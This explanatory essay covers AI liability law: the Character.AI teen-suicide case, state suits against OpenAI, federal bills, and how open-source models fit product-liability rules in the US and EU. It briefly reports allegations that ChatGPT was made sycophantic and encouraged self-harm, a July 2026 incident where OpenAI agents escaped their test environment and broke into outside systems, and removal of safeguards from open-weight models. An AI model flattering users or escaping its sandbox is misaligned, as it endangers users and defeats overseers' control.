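Megan Garcia's lawsuit tested who besides the company that runs a chatbot can be held liable for harm. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed language models before leaving to start the company.

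The main ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage she had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so she decided only that the claims could succeed if Garcia proved those allegations.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, a component's maker can be liable if a defect in the component causes the harm, or if the maker plays a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and that integration creates the defect that causes the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI and supplied the computing hardware without which the app could not have existed. Conway found these allegations sufficient. She wrote that it would not have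 been enough for Character Technologies to have used similar technology that Google had made public.

She also allowed a claim that Google had aided wrongdoing by Character Technologies, which required actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its earlier model, and to cloud services tailored to the start-up's needs. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that the claim could have failed if Google had later produced evidence that it or Character Technologies had dealt with those dangers. Google denied that it had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

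The ruling supports Surman's view that responsibility can extend up the value chain, and Conway reached it without a new federal law. But Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A lab that sells standard access to thousands of customers would be harder to sue for aiding one of them, because routine business services do not count as substantial help. The lab might still be liable for supplying a defective component.

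Conway's reasoning on products is less helpful to the user in Surman's example. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as the failure to check users' ages or the characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Bad advice is an expression, so a user harmed by it would need to identify a design fault behind it, perhaps the lack of a safeguard for people in crisis. The negligence claim could cover more. Conway found that the defendants had a duty of care because they had allegedly released something that created a foreseeable risk, and could control that risk. This control is close to what Surman meant by the ability to mitigate harm.

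The defendants also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared" to decide at that stage that the output was speech.

No jury heard the evidence, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case, allowing 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The agreement covered Google and the founders as well as Character.AI, and the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available when Duffy reported the agreement for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The case therefore gave no public answer on how a developer's supplier and the company running the chatbot should share a loss.

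### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately but used the same lawyers and shared large passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, Tech Policy Press). Florida had sued in June.

The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it simulate compassion to win users' trust. They also allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage self-harm. They argue that OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders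 and protections for younger users.

OpenAI both trains the models and runs ChatGPT, so the states do not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. They can support a claim about misleading statements by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, without tracing each harmful reply to its cause inside the model. Such a claim would be harder to make against a lab whose model reaches people only through another company's chatbot, because those users may never have seen the lab's statements.

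The states want damages, civil penalties, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT and strengthen its protections. Such orders would resemble the last stage of Surman's process, in which the responsible company must fix the problem. Some of the states' demands go well beyond that stage and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

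### The AI LEAD Act and state law

Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. As Arnold had proposed, it would treat AI systems as products, and it would let injured people bring product liability claims under federal law. A deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it could be liable as if it were the developer. In Surman's example, the two companies would probably argue over whether fine-tuning was a substantial modification. Like the SECURE Data Act, the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

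For now, state law matters most. Garcia relied on Florida's negligence and product liability law, and the attorneys general on their states' consumer protection laws. Arnold and the trial lawyers had asked Congress to preserve state remedies in any federal AI legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried again to limit state regulation with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to prepare legislation overriding them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and ten months later the eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts.

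## Open-source AI and how liability should treat it, 2023 to December 2026

Surman expected openness to make liability easier to assign, because outsiders could examine a system and trace the cause of harm. He also asked for liability rules that would not leave open-source developers "paralyzed by fear of liability claims". These two positions need separate arguments, because a model can be easy to examine and still cause harm that somebody has to pay for.

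### The case for openness

Surman argues that open models are easier to scrutinise, that research on them helps people test closed models, that they support competition, and that openness helps to assign responsibility.

The claim about scrutiny is largely right. A researcher who has a model's weights can run as many tests as they like and repeat them a year later on exactly the same model, whereas a company that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it. In *Open (For Business)*, which Surman linked to, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) agree that the most open systems allow some auditing that would otherwise be impossible. But they warn against expecting as much from open AI as from ordinary open-source software. Firefox's code contains the instructions the browser follows, while even complete code and documentation for an AI model do not show exactly how it will behave.

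Surman argued that open models help people test closed ones. He cited researchers who had used open-source AI to develop a way to test the safety filters of chatbots, including popular proprietary ones. Their work also revealed a possible method of attack, which could help attackers until the companies fixed the weakness.

On competition, Surman argued that open models give American start-ups "building blocks" and keep dominant vendors from locking customers in. The work of Widder and her co-authors gives that argument little support. They found that only a few large companies can afford to train a large model from scratch and run it for many users, so a start-up with free weights may still have to rent computers from the companies it hopes to challenge. They cited Mozilla's announcement of Mozilla.ai as an example of the belief that openness can make competition fairer.

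Open models have since become much stronger competitors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, shows that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. The top four models on a leading index were closed, but the next four were open. The cost of running open models is still a problem. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other.

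### What a court would need

The claim about responsibility matters most for liability, and Surman's example of the mental-health chatbot tests it well. If the lab had published its model's weights, the injured user's lawyers could put her questions to the original model to check whether the fault existed before the fine-tuning. With a closed model, they would need the lab's cooperation or a court order.

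The rest of her case would depend on other evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What the chatbot told her | Deployer |
| The fine-tuned model, its instructions and its filters | What the deployer changed | Deployer |
| Training data | Where the bad advice may have come from | Developer for the original model, deployer for the fine-tuning |
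| Test records | What each company knew before release | Developer and deployer |

The original weights contain none of this in a form a court could use. The logs are essential because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question may produce a harmless answer the next time. Test records matter especially in a negligence case, because a company that saw a warning and ignored it is much worse off than one that tested carefully and found nothing.

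*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which Surman also linked to, separates access to a model from access to the material needed to analyse its risks, such as training data and test results. A developer can publish the model and withhold the rest. Solaiman, who worked for the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also noted that a company hosting its own model can track how people use it, while downloadable models are hard to track. A closed model may therefore leave better evidence of what happened. Surman's privacy advice adds to the difficulty of getting evidence, because a chatbot that runs entirely on the user's device may leave no company with a log of its use.

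An injured user may not know which lab to sue. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warned in a joint report that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They recommended an "AI bill of materials" listing a system's components. This list would help the injured user more than published weights would, and companies could provide it for closed models too. Openness helps investigators locate a fault in a model, but proving who is responsible depends mainly on records that companies can keep private while calling their models open.

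### Open weights and open source

Surman warned the senators that "not everything that is labeled as 'open' actually is". Widder and her co-authors gave the example of Llama 2. Meta called it open source, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said it was not.

Solaiman uses a more exact vocabulary, with six levels of access: fully closed, released in stages, hosted by the developer, available to other programs through an interface, downloadable, and fully open. By these definitions, Llama 2 is downloadable but not fully open, because Meta withheld the training data.

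The OSI published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, which a developer may have no right to share. Surman described the rule more strictly in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2025), when he said people must be able to retrain the model on the same data. He compared Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek to a street hot dog, saying "you just don't know what's in it".

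None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's September 2026 report came with the data information the OSI asks for. The report muddles the standard slightly by printing the ten points of the OSI's older software definition, which do not mention training data. Fully open models exist, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and a Swiss national model trained on public supercomputers, but most people use other models.

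This makes it difficult to write a liability rule for "open-source AI". If legislators gave special treatment only to models that meet the OSI's definition, none of the sixteen would qualify. Extending it to every downloadable model would reward developers who withhold the information an injured person might need.

### What "proportionate" liability could mean

Surman distinguishes between small non-profits and large companies to support his request for a "proportionate approach to open source". A small non-profit may earn nothing from its model, has no control over the people who download it, and could close after a single lawsuit. A large company can pay for testing and insurance, and may profit indirectly from its model, for instance by selling cloud services to users.

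He did not say how much less the non-profit should owe. Negligence law, unlike strict liability, would already give it some protection, although courts do not usually lower the standard of care just because a defendant is poor. Open-source licences commonly disclaim liability, but the user of a mental-health chatbot never agreed to the licence for the underlying model.

Size and openness can also support different conclusions about a developer's liability. A large company might publish its data, code and test results, while a small non-profit publishes only weights. Surman wanted the law to consider both factors but did not say which should count for more. He also did not say who would cover the rest of an injured user's losses if a developer paid less, though those losses are the same whether the model came from a volunteer project or from Meta.

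### Arnold's proposal and the "red herring"

Arnold told the same forum that Congress should consider holding developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or published model weights. The developer cannot take back the weights, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Existing law might find that the criminal's deliberate act relieves the developer of responsibility, which would leave victims to sue a criminal with little money.

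Arnold had noticed a loophole in a narrower rule that would punish companies only for letting thieves take their weights. A company could escape liability by publishing the weights, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen". But Arnold also called open release a major source of innovation and suggested two ways to limit the damage to it. Developers could apply for a safe harbour, which protects those who meet set conditions from liability, or Congress could restrict the rule to the largest developers and exclude smaller, decentralised projects. The second option is close to the distinction Surman wanted.

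Surman did not answer Arnold directly, but in his interview with Miller he called the idea that AI's future security risks were attached to open source a "red herring". He accepted that AI posed those risks, but said open source "adds transparency" because many people look for faults and try to fix them.

An incident in July 2026 partly supports Surman. Agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, left their test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026), Hugging Face could not contain the intrusion with closed American models and used a Chinese open-weight model to help end it.

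Other evidence supports Arnold. The House committees reported that people could remove the safeguards from a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars. An American developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also cited public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn had used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut off the attacker's access.

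Surman was right that closed models also carry serious risks, but "red herring" goes too far. When many people look for faults in a program, they can improve it for users who want it to be safe, but they cannot repair the copy held by someone who wants the dangerous version. This problem is specific to published weights.

Arnold's remedy also has a weakness. A developer cannot estimate what every future criminal might do with its model, so strict liability without a workable safe harbour could end open releases by large American companies. Strict liability would be much harder to enforce against developers in China. American companies could still download Chinese models, and the victims of an attack using one of them would be no better off.

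### Mozilla and California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to holding developers responsible for misuse of their models. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to guard against "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons and very damaging cyberattacks, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. It would not have imposed the strict liability Arnold had suggested.

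Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, objected in a letter of 8 August (Mozilla, 2024). They asked for "tailored and proportionate" responsibility that took into account each company's ability to cause or prevent harm. They called the bill's demand for "reasonable assurance" too vague, and worried that it also covered versions of a model that other people had modified. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

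The comparison is weak because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, whereas the bill targeted models that might help people do things they otherwise could not. The objection about modified versions is stronger. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise later changes, yet the bill could have left it responsible for inexpensive modifications.

Legislators changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" before passing the bill, but Mozilla remained opposed. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider "the serious harm this bill may do to the open source ecosystem" and to pursue alternatives. One concern was that regulators would not have to relax the computing thresholds as models proved safe, so the rules might eventually reach start-ups and universities. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (Gluck, *California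 Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

The $100 million threshold did roughly what Surman had asked of the Senate by separating the largest developers from small non-profits. The risk to small projects was mainly indirect, since a company such as Meta might stop publishing the models they built on. Mozilla's opposition suggests that it wanted proportionate liability to protect large companies' releases too, which Surman had not made clear in his statement.

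### The exemptions in European law

The European Union has enacted a distinction much like Surman's. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even without proof that they were careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

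Under the directive's introductory text, supply by a non-profit generally falls outside commercial activity, while supply in exchange for money, or for personal data used for most purposes, falls within it. The directive does not settle whether a large company that gives away weights to attract customers is liable. A court could well hold that it is, because under the directive a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it.

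When an exempt component causes harm, the company that built it into a commercial product is liable. Suppose the mental-health company builds its chatbot on a model that a non-profit lab published under a free licence. If a defect in the model injures a user, the directive lets her claim compensation from the company but not from the lab. In the earlier example, where the loss is $1,000,000 and the deployer has only $100,000, $900,000 of her loss would go uncompensated. If the lab had supplied the model commercially, it and the company could be jointly and severally liable, and she could collect the full amount from the lab. In either case, she would first have to persuade the court that the chatbot was defective software, because the directive does not treat information by itself as a product.

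The exclusion protects public-interest developers, as Surman wanted, but it does so by concentrating liability on the deployer, which he had warned against. Compulsory insurance for deployers or a compensation fund could cover the gap, though Surman proposed neither.

The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records, and it must presume the product defective if the defendant refuses. This applies to both closed and open models. But an exempt lab would not be a defendant, so the claimant might need other national rules to obtain its training and test records.

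The EU's AI Act, which regulates and fines companies but does not compensate victims, has separate open-source exemptions. It generally excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

Developers of general-purpose models have a narrower exemption. If they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free licence, they do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, get no exemption. European Commission guidelines from 2025 also exclude licences that forbid commercial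 use or require separate permission above a certain number of users, which partly addresses Surman's concern about false labels.

Exempt developers can skip documentation that includes an account of how they trained and tested the model. The mental-health company and its injured user would both want to see that account. The Act therefore treats openness as a substitute for some of the records that published weights do not contain.

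### The 2026 framework paper

In 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts to work out what openness means in AI. The resulting paper, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by François, Surman and others, describes a system's data, code, weights and documentation separately, so a developer can be open about one and closed about another. The paper intentionally sets no list of requirements for calling a model open. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma moved in the same direction in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), replacing the term "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI".

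This improves on Surman's 2023 statement, which mentioned a spectrum but mostly treated open source as a single thing. A court or regulator could use the new vocabulary to ask which component it needs and who has withheld it. But a legislator who wants to exempt open-source developers still has to decide how much openness is enough.

The paper also argues that nobody can judge safety from the model alone. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), a blog post about the paper, Surman wrote that the safeguards, the moderation and the setting where people use a model matter just as much. This makes sense for the mental-health chatbot, since the same model might be safe with a crisis filter and dangerous without one.

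It is also hard to reconcile with what he told the Senate. If the surrounding system determines much of the risk, the deployer, which controls that system, should probably bear more of the liability. Castro had made a similar argument in 2023, while Surman emphasised faults "baked into" the model. The approach doesn't address Arnold's point either, because a criminal running a downloaded model controls the surrounding system and can leave out every safeguard.

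### Chinese models and American start-ups

In 2023, Surman promised building blocks for American start-ups but did not say where the blocks would come from. By August 2026, Chinese developers had built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten.

The joint House report of 20 November 2026 examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Smalley (2026) wrote in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. According to IANS's account of the report, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any of the Chinese developers.

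These companies are using open models much as Surman said they would, but both Republican committee chairmen consider the trend a security risk. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so a start-up that builds on one could lose government customers. They also doubt that open models prevent dependence on a supplier. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

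The chairmen wrote their report to argue for American alternatives, and they overlook an advantage of downloaded weights in their comparison with Huawei's network equipment. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees acknowledged greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Alibaba cannot switch off those copies, just as it could not recall copies that a criminal had downloaded. It could stop publishing new models, and Airbnb would then have to keep an ageing one or change suppliers.

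In response, the chairmen call for more openness from American developers, including a national effort to build open-weight models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Surman had asked Congress to encourage openness so that people could scrutinise AI and hold companies responsible. Legislators are now considering openness mainly as a way to compete with China, and a model can serve that purpose without its developer disclosing any training data.
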